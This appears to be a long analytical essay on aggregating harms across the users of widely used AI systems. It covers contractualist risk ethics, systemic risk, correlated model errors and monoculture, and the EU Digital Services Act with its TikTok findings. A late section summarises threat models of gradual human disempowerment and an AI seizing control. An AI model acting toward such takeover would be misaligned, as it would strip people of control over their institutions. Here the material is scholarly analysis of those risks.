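The argument against the ex post view uses another set of lotteries. Ninety-nine million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and anyone who holds the winning ticket will die. We can either stop the lottery or save 99 million other people from a broken finger. There is a 99% chance that someone will die, so ex post theorists treat the case as if Ted held 99 million tickets himself, ignore the broken fingers and stop the lottery.

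Suppose that only Bill has to enter, with a single ticket. His risk of death is one in 100 million, and everyone would agree that we may prevent the broken fingers instead of sparing him that risk. After all, driving someone with a broken finger to hospital puts pedestrians at a tiny risk too. But Bill's risk was the same when 99 million people were playing. Francis argues that if his claim was too weak to rule out preventing the broken fingers when he was alone, it can't become strong enough just because other people hold tickets. No one else in the lottery faces a 99% risk either. The ex post theorist must either strengthen Bill's claim because of what may happen to strangers or invent a claim that belongs to nobody. Both violate the separateness of persons, which was the reason for limiting aggregation.

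Francis's alternative, "ex ante claims, ex post relevance", separates three things that philosophers had grouped together as the strength of a claim. The first is how much the claim adds to the total, and the second is its power to make competing claims irrelevant. Francis measures both by expected harm, so they are tiny when the risk is tiny. The third is the claim's ability to stay relevant against stronger claims, which Francis measures by the worst that could happen to the person. A New Yorker could die, so her claim still counts when weighed against a Texan's claim to be saved from certain death. The eight million New Yorkers' claims of 0.01 each total 80,000 and the Texans' claims total 10,000, so on this view we protect New York.

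| Choice | Standard ex ante view | Most common ex post views | Francis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save Ted, or 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million | Save Ted | Save the 800 | Save the 800 |
| Save 100 Texans, or remove a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers die | Save the Texans | Save the Texans | Protect the New Yorkers |
| Prevent 99 million broken fingers, or a 99% chance that Ted dies | Protect Ted | Protect Ted | Protect Ted |
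| Prevent 99 million broken fingers, or a 99% chance that one unknown person among 99 million dies | Prevent the broken fingers | Stop the lottery | Prevent the broken fingers |

Many people will dislike the last line of the table. On Francis's view, as on the standard ex ante view, enough trivial harms can outweigh a death as long as nobody knows who will die. Francis considers a choice between preventing the death of one randomly chosen Californian and preventing a migraine for everyone in Texas, and accepts that we should prevent the migraines if there are enough of them. The philosopher Joe Horton thinks any theory with this result is inadequate. He argues that it would be bizarre to give a known person's life absolute priority over trivial harms but let those harms outweigh an unknown person's life.

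Francis replies with the example of in-flight entertainment screens. By one estimate, air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these screens causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year. Few people think it obvious that airlines should therefore do without them. If making the screens instead leaked a chemical certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy, the case for stopping would seem much stronger.

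The example supports Francis's observation that people react differently to known and unknown victims, but that reaction may be wrong. Pollution deaths are easy to ignore because they are spread thinly and nobody can trace them to a particular screen. The disagreement is about whether a person's claim should have the same force regardless of how many others share the risk. Francis says that readers who still want to prevent the unknown death must give up that principle and find another reason to reject full aggregation.

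### Risks that repeat

The arguments so far treat each decision on its own, but a company that runs a large system takes small risks every day. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* lists three judgements that are hard to reconcile. The first is that saving a life is more important than preventing any number of headaches. The second is that, in a single choice, we should prevent a large enough number of headaches rather than a small enough risk of death. The third is that we may keep making that choice, even though we know that in the long run somebody will die.

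In *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, Dougherty (2013) illustrates the difficulty with a patient who has swallowed poison and also has a headache. One antidote is certain to save her life but won't help the headache. A second will almost certainly do both, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. Giving her the second antidote seems fine, and if it is fine for her, it should be fine for each patient after her. But after ten billion patients, the chance that at least one has died is about 99.995%. We have cured billions of headaches and almost certainly let a few people die whom the first antidote would have saved. If we may not openly trade a life for headache cures, it is hard to see why we may use a method that is practically certain to have the same result.

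Dougherty doesn't say which belief we should give up. One option is to deny that a risk we may take once is one we may take any number of times. Parfit thought we should not ignore a very small chance when it affects very many people. Lazar argues that we can keep all three judgements if we consider people's prospects as well as the eventual outcome. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, also combines the two, by counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, instead argues that different kinds of case need different models of risk.

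### The luckless and the doomed

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, defends a version of the ex ante view that depends on why we don't know who the victim will be. Suppose a government has only two ways to avert a catastrophe. One will kill exactly one of 40 million Californians, and the other will cause Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, to lose a leg. In one case, a cloud of dust will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, but it is already determined. In another case, a giant roulette wheel will pick the victim by a truly random process. Otsuka would sacrifice Bob's leg in both cases, but Steuwer would do so only in the dust case.

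The argument starts from the idea that we must be able to justify an action to each person. A president could try to justify the decision to the Californian with the predisposition, whoever that is. But when a wheel decides who dies, then until it has spun there is no particular person who is going to die, and so no such person to whom the president could justify the decision. Every Californian has an excellent chance of survival before the spin, and whoever dies does so through bad luck.

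Steuwer supports the distinction with a wartime story that may not be true. In the story, only one in four pilots at an Allied air base in the South Pacific survived their assigned missions. Under another plan, half of the planes would have carried extra bombs instead of fuel for the return flight. Half of the pilots would have died and the other half would have been safe, doubling the survival rate, but the base rejected the plan. According to Steuwer, the plan was repugnant because it doomed particular men.

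This version removes a company's incentive to remain ignorant, because a doomed user has a full complaint whether or not the company knows who she is. The victims of the dosage error may well be doomed in this sense. The assistant misstates the safe interval when a user words the question in one unusual way, and people don't choose their wording at random. Someone who learned English late, or who speaks a particular dialect, may have been bound to ask that way. But the distinction is hard to apply when nobody knows how a fault arises, and it matters only if some events really are random. Rüger doubts that any are, and thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it has to assume that some are.

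Steuwer also objects that, on the ex post view, whether a decision is permissible can depend on how many people it covers, even if each person's risk stays the same. In the example, a pollutant in California's groundwater will cause each of 40 million residents to lose a little finger. A chemical can prevent this, but it gives each person an independent one-in-40-million chance of death. If the state government decides for everyone, there is a 63% chance that somebody dies. An ex post theorist may say that the lost fingers are irrelevant next to that, so using the chemical is wrong. If Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents, the chance is just over 1%, so the county is permitted to use it. The same is true of every other county that is small enough.

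The likelihood that somebody is harmed rises with the number of users, so the ex post view may at first appeal to someone who thinks wider reach should make an assessment stricter. But that likelihood also rises when we merely define the decision to cover more people, which has no effect on anyone's safety. A company could take advantage of this by launching a risky feature in one small country after another and assessing each launch separately.

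### Ordinary risks and a captain in the fog

Fried objects that the ex post view would rule out almost all ordinary activity, which John Broome called "moral gridlock". Scanlon avoids gridlock by treating accidents differently. He would interrupt the match for Jones, but he would also let a company build new transmission towers for better reception if it took adequate precautions, even though some workers would probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's.

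Fried doubts that the difference between Jones and the workers matters so much. Suppose a vaccine kills one person in a million and we give it to ten million people. We can describe the same act as a tiny risk to each person or as ten expected deaths. It would make no sense to permit it under one description and forbid it under the other.

Ex ante theorists avoid gridlock but, as Fried argued, mostly end up aggregating. Francis's view does the same in ordinary cases, because its limit on aggregation has an effect only when some individual faces a large expected harm.

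*A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk, 2024) raises a different problem. A ship's captain has medicine that three islands need. Without it, the only person on island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. If the captain must choose between A and B, limited aggregation favours B. Between B and C it favours C, and between C and A it favours A, because losing a finger is too minor a harm to count against a death.

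The ship is in thick fog. The captain knows that one island is close, that another is further away but still within reach, and that the third is out of reach. There are three equally likely possibilities:

| Closer island | Further island | Limited aggregation favours |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | B, the further |
| B | C | C, the further |
| C | A | A, the further |

The people on the further island would have a stressful wait for the medicine, but the stress is too minor to change these verdicts. The captain ought to head for the further island wherever the ship is, so it seems the captain need not wait for the fog to lift. But from each islander's point of view, the chance of rescue is one in three under either plan, and rescue comes without the wait if the captain goes to the closer island. All 1,001,001 islanders would therefore vote for the closer one.

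On an ex ante version of limited aggregation, the captain should head for the closer island but turn round if the fog lifts, wherever the ship is. On an ex post version, the captain should head for the further island, against the interests of everyone who needs the medicine. Kowalczyk expects some readers to reject limited aggregation because of this and others to accept one of the two results. Full aggregation avoids the puzzle because its supporters would save a million fingers rather than one life, so the further island would not be the better choice in all three positions. Few product decisions will resemble the puzzle, which relies on an unusual pattern of risks. But it shows that a company could follow either version consistently and end up doing something very hard to defend.

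### The delay and the dosage error

Limited aggregation is easiest to apply when the operator of a chokepoint system knows who the victims are. Suppose the company learns that its painkiller advice is about to damage the livers of patients it can name, each of whom would lose ten years of healthy life. On this view, losing twelve hours a year to a confirmation screen is too minor to count against that harm. The company should therefore correct the advice before it removes the screen, even if the screen delayed 800 billion people instead of 800 million.

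Usually the company knows only that one user in 100,000 will suffer the damage. An ex post theorist can still dismiss the delay, because it is practically certain that thousands of people will lose ten years each. On the standard ex ante view, the company should compare each user's expected losses. The dosage error takes an average of about 53 minutes of healthy life a year from each user, and the screen makes each user wait twelve hours. Unless waiting counts for very little, the delay is the worse fault for every user. Full aggregation gave the same result, and Francis's view does too, since no user's expected loss from the dosage error is large enough to make the delay irrelevant.

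The ex ante view and Francis's view disagree when fixing the dosage error would mean leaving an identified person to suffer a grave harm. Suppose another fault is certain to damage one identified user's liver, and the engineers have time to repair only one of the two faults. On the standard ex ante view, they should protect that user and leave about 8,000 others to suffer the same injury. Francis would have them correct the dosage advice. A risk assessment that limits aggregation should not use a rule that lets one known injury outweigh 8,000 unknown ones of the same kind.

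Whichever version a company adopts, it has to add up everything that one person loses before calling the loss trivial. The separateness of persons doesn't count against adding up harms within a single life. A delay of two minutes a day over 50 years comes to about 25 days, and the delays from 30 such services come to about two years. Waiting is much less bad than losing life, but two years of it may still be too much to dismiss as a trivial annoyance.

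## The case that wide reach changes the kind of harm

Full and limited aggregation both start from harms to individuals but differ on when to add them up. On another view, even a correct total leaves out part of what happens when most people depend on one system. Supporters of this view often draw an analogy to finance, where regulators worry less about one bank failing than about many failing together.

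### Breakdown of a whole system

Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, define systemic risk in banking as the chance of "breakdowns in an entire system" rather than in individual banks. Such a breakdown is evident when most or all of the parts fail together. Hacker and colleagues cite a similar definition from a 2010 EU regulation, which covers disruptions of the financial system that could seriously damage the EU's internal market and the real economy.

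Banks can fail together for several reasons. A large shock can hit the whole economy. One bank's default can bring down its creditors, whose defaults can then bring down their own creditors. Or a loss at one bank can make people withdraw their money from others that have taken similar risks, even if those banks owe each other nothing.

The evidence is weak for the best-known picture, in which one bank's failure topples others like dominoes. When Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits in it or had lent to it. The government protected all of its creditors. Kaufman and Scott cite a congressional study which found that, without this protection, only 27 other banks would have become insolvent even if creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss. Historically, trouble at one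 American bank spread almost exclusively to banks with the same or similar exposures.

If AI resembles banking in this respect, an assessor should look for things that many people depend on before looking for chains of failures. Users of the same assistant are like banks that have all lent to the same borrower, because a single failure can harm all of them even if they have no dealings with each other.

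Hacker and colleagues draw on finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems to propose four criteria for systemic risk from AI and platforms:

1. *Scale and scope.* The damage affects a large part of a system.
2. *Collective harm.* The damage exceeds the sum of harms to individuals, for instance because an institution stops working.
3. *Irreversibility.* The damage may be lasting or impossible to undo.
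4. *Complexity.* Connections between the parts let a failure spread in ways that are hard to predict.

They apply the criteria to false statements by chatbots. Getting someone's birthday wrong is a local problem. Even a grave error, such as ChatGPT's false claim linking a Norwegian man to child murder, may not be a systemic risk if such errors are rare. The risk becomes systemic when falsehoods are so common that people stop trusting sources of information, including evidence in court.

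By these criteria, the delay from the confirmation screen has scale but little else. The dosage error also has scale, and its victims never recover, but the damage is still the sum of individual injuries. The closed newsroom meets all four criteria. The town loses an institution and may never get another paper, and nobody who designed the summaries was thinking about council contracts.

However, the criteria have no thresholds, and Hacker and colleagues don't say how many of them a risk must meet. They apply the criteria to large-scale discrimination, false statements and environmental damage, and all three qualify. Environmental damage would qualify even if thousands of small companies caused it. So the criteria help identify grave harms to society, but they don't show what one system's reach adds to the harm.

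### What correlation does to the total

Statistics can describe one possible effect of wide reach more exactly. Suppose a system has N users, each with the same chance p of suffering some harm in a year. For each user, let X be 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The expected number of users harmed in a year is Np, whether or not the harms are connected.

The variance, which measures how widely the yearly total spreads around that average, does depend on the connection. Each X has variance p(1 − p). If r is the correlation between any two users' outcomes, the covariance of each pair is rp(1 − p). The variance of a total is the sum of all the individual variances plus the covariances, counting each pair twice, which gives N(N − 1) covariance terms:

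variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)rp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

If a million users each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmed in a given year, the expected number of victims is 1,000, whether or not the harms are correlated. With no correlation, the standard deviation is about 32, so almost every year has between 900 and 1,100 victims. With a correlation of only 0.01 between any two users, the standard deviation is about 3,160. A correlation that weak is too small to notice by comparing two users, but its effect adds up across the 500 billion pairs that a million users form.

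Because the total can't fall below zero, a standard deviation three times the average means that bad years are far worse than usual. But an assessor can't tell from the correlation alone how bad they are. The correlation is about 0.01 both for a system that harms about 11,000 people in one year out of eleven and nobody in the other ten, and for a system that harms about 990 people every year and also has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of harming all million users. An assessor would want to treat these systems differently, so they need to know more than r.

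When harms to different users are correlated, adding users does little to even out good and bad years. If the harms are uncorrelated, the standard deviation falls from about 3% of the average with a million users to 0.3% with 100 million, which is why insurers like to have many customers. With a correlation of 0.01, it never falls below about three times the average. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reaches a similar result for AI agents that share a foundation model, a general model that companies adapt for many uses. Part of the risk remains however many agents there are, because they all depend on the same model. The paper, by two US Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, uses illustrative numbers, so it doesn't show how large the remaining risk is.

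Injuries that happen at the same time can do more harm than the same number spread over many years, because each injury can become worse when others are happening too. Suppose hospitals can treat 1,500 of these injuries a year, and every patient beyond that number dies. With about 1,000 injuries every year, nobody dies. If 11,000 injuries happen in one year out of eleven and none in the others, the average number of injuries is the same, but 9,500 patients die in that year, an average of more than 860 deaths a year. A supporter of full aggregation can account for this by letting severity depend on the number of victims. The usual mistake is to measure the severity of one case in isolation and then multiply by the number of cases.

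Clustering also has an advantage, because doctors are more likely to notice 11,000 liver injuries in a year than 1,000, and more likely to trace them to a common cause.

### When everyone uses the same algorithm

*Algorithmic monoculture* occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The obvious danger is that if the algorithm fails in unfamiliar conditions, all its users fail with it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can also make decisions worse in normal conditions, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

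In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The recruiters make independent errors, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 200, 100 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. A recruiter puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (In this example, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor, 0.5 for recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm.) The average value of a firm's hire is then:

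| The firm uses | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| The algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both adopt it and get 123.6, although both would have got 124.1 by keeping their recruiters. If the firms share a ranking, whichever chooses second is left with the algorithm's second choice. An independent recruiter would have judged the remaining candidates afresh. A firm that adopts the algorithm also leaves weaker candidates for its rival, and it has no reason to consider that harm.

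The loss in this example is less than half a percent. If the algorithm put the best candidate first 61% of the time, sharing it would leave both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) sets a limit on the loss in a more general version of the model, with any number of firms and sources of advice. (The Kleinberg of the 2021 paper is Jon.) When no firm can gain by switching sources, the firms' hires are together worth at least half as much as they would be under the best possible combination of sources.

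They call this answer "rather reassuring", though a loss of half is large. The limit also assumes that each source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If a source can be systematically wrong about some candidates, the loss has no upper limit. The calculation also counts only the value that employers get, so it leaves out any harm to an applicant whom every employer rejects.

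In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) divide the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. If three employers each wrongly reject 20% of applicants and their errors are unrelated, all three will wrongly reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of applicants. If all three in fact wrongly reject 4%, the ratio is 5.

In experiments with credit and census data, models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples did. The two sets of models were almost equally accurate, so testing each model alone would have missed the difference. The overlap in failures was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, which means an audit that compares only groups can miss people whom every system fails.

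Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. Image classifiers built on a shared model were less likely to fail the same people than classifiers trained from scratch on a small dataset. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the shared model's broader training kept the classifiers from learning the small dataset's quirks. A common component can therefore reduce shared errors if it replaces something worse.

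*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, they would interview the same people, and 75% would get none.

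Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and interview decisions don't show who is eventually hired. In a fuller simulation, each firm had one post to fill and each applicant could accept only one offer. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, on average, when all the firms used one model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. The firms did worst in that case, hiring fewer of the best applicants than when they used different models.

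### Whether rival models make different mistakes

Users of a flawed assistant could protect themselves by consulting another one, if it doesn't have the same flaw. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, even when different companies had built them.

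Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. By the formula for correlated outcomes, averaging three equally good forecasters with that correlation reduces error variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent.

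Part of that correlation is automatic, because both errors in each pair depend on the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they worked independently. Spiro's models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also old by late-2026 standards. Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus, but the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

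Whether two models' errors look correlated can depend on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose each model answers 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. Now suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the other half right. Both will then be wrong on 8% of all questions, even if their errors on the harder half are unrelated. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that much of the apparent correlation in earlier studies disappeared after accounting for question difficulty, and that some correlations became slightly negative.

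That doesn't prove the models were independent. Researchers usually judge how hard a question is by how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, questions about it will look hard, and adjusting for difficulty will hide the correlation the researchers are looking for. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations fell to the level of noise, but they reappeared when the comparison included more varied models.

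*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) addresses part of the problem by testing whether models that write similarly make the same mistakes. For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou used the other models to estimate how tempting the wrong answers to each question were, then measured how often the pair shared a wrong answer beyond what that would predict. They judged how similar the patterns in two models' writing were by how much better a compression program could shrink their answers together than separately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers predicted almost none of the variation in shared errors.

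Using another company's assistant gives some protection, but less than the separate brand suggests. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have equally accurate models that disagree about individual people, but that standard training often doesn't produce this variety unless developers aim for it.

### Harms that build up over time

A fault can also do more harm than a yearly total suggests if it leaves society less able to cope with the next one. Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the four criteria, develops this idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Existential risks threaten to destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Kasirzadeh argues that such a catastrophe could come from smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, that accumulate until they pass critical thresholds. Other writers on the subject usually imagine one decisive event, such as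 a superintelligent AI seizing control.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the steps from AI's harms to social collapse. AI causes manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. These harms reduce trust and weaken political and economic institutions. Weakened institutions are less able to contain further harm, so the problems reinforce each other. Eventually a sequence of crises causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

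*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how institutions could stop serving human interests without a final crisis. In this process, companies replace workers with AI and then let it make more of their decisions, while AI also produces more of the culture and does more of the work of government. The paper quotes an earlier account by Critch and Russell, in which competition drives the process because automated firms act faster and prefer to trade with one another.

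*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) divides a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, the harms together will be much worse than the sum of the separate harms, and the result will be catastrophic. The closed newsroom shows how the second claim could be true. If someone circulates a fake recording of a candidate in a town with a newspaper, a reporter may expose it within a day. After the paper closes, the same recording could decide an election. Bales argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately leaves aside most of AI's benefits.

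The weakest part of these accounts is the assumption that nobody successfully pushes back. Jedlička points out that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes the harms worse, but none that limits them. In practice, people who fear a technology organise against it, and politicians respond.

The total damage depends heavily on how quickly society repairs it. Suppose AI reduces public trust by two points a year on a 100-point scale, and society repairs a fifth of the accumulated damage each year. The damage then levels off at ten points. If society repairs only a twentieth each year, it levels off at 40. It grows without limit only if repair stops or new damage keeps accelerating.

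So we can't conclude that harms will end in catastrophe just because they accumulate. The accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues also depend on AI damaging society's means of repair faster than people can restore them. That is plausible in a town that has lost its only reporter. Neither account shows that it will happen to whole societies, but Jedlička's historical examples don't rule it out.

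### Replacing one system with a thousand

An assessor can separate the effects of concentration from those of heavy use by imagining replacing the system with a thousand independent ones that together serve the same people and have the same average harm rate. Any harm that would disappear is due to concentration, and the rest comes from adding up individual harms across many users.

The confirmation screen does the same harm either way, because each user loses the same time whichever assistant shows the screen.

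The dosage error would still injure about 8,000 people a year on average, but a single bad update could no longer injure users everywhere. In the example with a million users and a correlation of 0.01, suppose each of the thousand systems has 1,000 users and outcomes are correlated only among users of the same system. The average remains 1,000 victims, but the standard deviation falls from about 3,160 to about 105. The systems' errors would also affect different people, so someone who gets wrong advice from one assistant because of their dialect could get the right advice from another.

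The closed newsroom is a harder case, because if all thousand assistants summarise local news, readers still stop visiting the paper's site and the paper still closes. The harm is collective, but it comes from the total number of lost visits, which an assessor can add up across assistants. Concentration may still matter, because a paper could refuse to let an assistant with a thousandth of its readers use its reports, but could hardly refuse the one that most of them use. Gradual disempowerment would also largely remain if use were spread across many assistants, since competition among many firms drives it.

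Concentration matters more when attacks are deliberate. Nagaraj and Lee show that a shared model becomes a more attractive target as its use grows, if the attacker's reward increases with the number of users but the cost of the attack does not. Suppose an attack costs $1 million and earns $1 per user. An attack on one service with 800 million users would earn $800 million. If those users were split evenly among a thousand services, an attack on any one of them would earn $800,000, which is less than it costs, so there might be no attacks.

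The systems must be independent, and separate brands don't guarantee that. If a thousand brands run on the same foundation model, outcomes may be correlated between brands as well as within them. If the correlation between users of different brands were 0.005, half the correlation within a brand, the standard deviation in the million-user example would fall only to about 2,240.

Concentration also has benefits, which breaking up the system would remove. The $2 million repair costs only $250 per injury prevented because it protects 800 million users at once. If a thousand companies each had to spend $2 million to fix the same fault for 800,000 users, the cost would be $250,000 per injury prevented, and some companies would probably never fix it. So a harm that disappears under the test is a reason to look for ways to limit shared failures, such as releasing updates gradually, but not automatically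 a reason to break up the system.

### Is "systemic" too vague to measure?

Critics object that people call any harm "systemic" if they consider it important. Kaufman (1999), in *The Myth of Systemic Risk*, called it a "scare term" that regulators used to justify their own actions. Even the definition Kaufman later wrote with Scott relies on the word "breakdown", which the Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* calls "quite vague". Critics make the same complaint about the term in EU digital law. Hacker and colleagues also report a worry that computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers may each identify systemic risks in incompatible ways, with no agreed method for choosing between them.

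The vagueness causes practical problems. Taylor, in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, argues that governments need a clear definition and measure of systemic risk to limit bailouts, since a firm has no claim to a bailout if its failure would not be systemic. A risk assessment needs similar limits on what counts as systemic. Otherwise a company can change which faults it calls systemic depending on whether it wants a bigger safety budget or permission to launch.

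Supporters of the view can reply that an assessor can break "systemicness" into separate estimates of how many users one fault would affect, how often several systems fail the same person, and how long repairs would take. Jo and colleagues show that such estimates depend on what the assessor means by independence, and that a flexible enough definition can explain away any correlation. The assessor should therefore state which comparison they used, such as the thousand replacement systems, and report whether the conclusion holds under a different one.

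This reply works less well for failures that have never happened. After ten years without a shared breakdown, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. No company will wait long enough to measure a one-in-100,000 chance directly, so companies have to work from the structure of the system, listing which products rely on each component and estimating what would happen if it failed. The congressional study of Continental Illinois did much the same when it compared each bank's exposure with its capital.

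## The case for letting the number of users trigger legal duties: the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) regulates systemic risk without settling what the term means. It applies to services that carry other people's content or help users find it, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. A company takes on the strictest duties once about a tenth of the EU's population uses its service, and nobody has to show first that the service is dangerous.

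Lawmakers explain their reasons for the Act in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs before its binding articles. The first recital mentions risks to "society as a whole" as well as to individual users. According to a later one, very large services may cause societal risks "different in scope and impact from those caused by smaller platforms". A false rumour on a forum with 10,000 members can have little effect on a national election. But if a rumour reaches a tenth of the voters in a two-candidate election and persuades 2% of them to switch sides, the gap between the candidates changes by 0.4 percentage points, which can decide a close race.

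### How a user count leads to duties

Article 33 sets the threshold at 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must adjust this number if the EU's population changes by 5% or more, so that the threshold stays at about 10% of it. Companies publish their own user counts every six months. Once a service passes the threshold, the Commission can designate it as a very large platform or search engine, and the extra duties begin four months later.

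Under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, the company must then "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. It must do this at least once a year, and also before it releases any function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment has to cover four categories:

1. the spread of illegal content;
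2. negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, non-discrimination, consumer protection and media pluralism;
3. negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
4. negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being".

Article 34 also requires the company to examine its recommender systems and other algorithms, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising systems and use of data. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* explains that the duty applies to these parts of the service, not to individual posts. A recommender that spreads illegal posts widely is a systemic risk in the Act's sense, while a single illegal post is a matter for moderators.

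Under a further recital, companies judging which risks matter most should consider how severe and how probable a harm is, and "could assess" whether it may affect a large number of people and how hard it would be to reverse. The recital doesn't specify how to weigh a grave harm to a few people against a slight harm to many. It also doesn't specify whether probability means each user's chance of being harmed or the chance that somebody is, so a company can call the dosage error unlikely by using each user's chance.

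The Act treats the three invented cases differently. The dosage error counts as a risk to public health, and the closed newsroom as a risk to media pluralism. The confirmation screen is harder to classify, because losing twelve hours a year is hardly a "serious" consequence for anyone's well-being, although a lawyer might argue that it falls under consumer protection. The requirement that consequences be "serious" excludes trivial harms, somewhat as limited aggregation does, but it involves no comparison with graver harms.

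After identifying a risk, the company must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce it, which may include changing the design of the service. It must pay for an independent audit each year and later publish the audit report and its risk assessment, with confidential parts removed. It must also give data to researchers approved by a national authority. If the company breaks these rules, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

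### TikTok's feed

TikTok's "For You" feed plays one short video after another, chosen partly based on what the user has watched or liked. One more video takes a few seconds, and most people would call it entertainment. In February 2024 the Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had dealt properly with several risks, including addictive design.

Two years later, the European Commission announced its preliminary findings on addictive design in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). The findings concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. In the Commission's view, constantly rewarding users with new content shifts their brains into "autopilot mode", which research suggests may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control.

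The Commission found that TikTok's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also faulted TikTok's safeguards because the screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and the parental controls demanded time and skill from parents. The Commission based these findings on TikTok's risk assessment reports and internal data, a review of the scientific research, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. It wants TikTok to gradually disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective screen breaks and change its recommender.

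TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025. A fine of 6% of that amount would be about $11 billion.

The Commission is concerned with what repeated use of TikTok may do to a person's health and self-control, so the small effects add up within one life. Even someone who accepts only limited aggregation can take this harm seriously. The Commission does not add up lost time across users, although the total could be large. If infinite scroll kept 45 million people watching for ten extra minutes a day, they would spend more than 300,000 additional years on TikTok every year.

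The announcement includes no estimate of how many users are harmed. Night-time use doesn't prove that the design is at fault either, since a teenager who already can't sleep may open the app for that reason. But the Commission doesn't need to prove how many people TikTok has harmed, because it accuses the company of failing to examine a foreseeable risk properly and to reduce it. Under the Act, it can be an offence for a company not to find out who its victims will be, even though the standard ex ante view can give it a reason not to.

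On 6 November 2026 the European Commission added a second complaint about the feed, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of that type the feed recommends. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. A single sad video would not harm most people, but the feed may show hundreds to someone who is already depressed.

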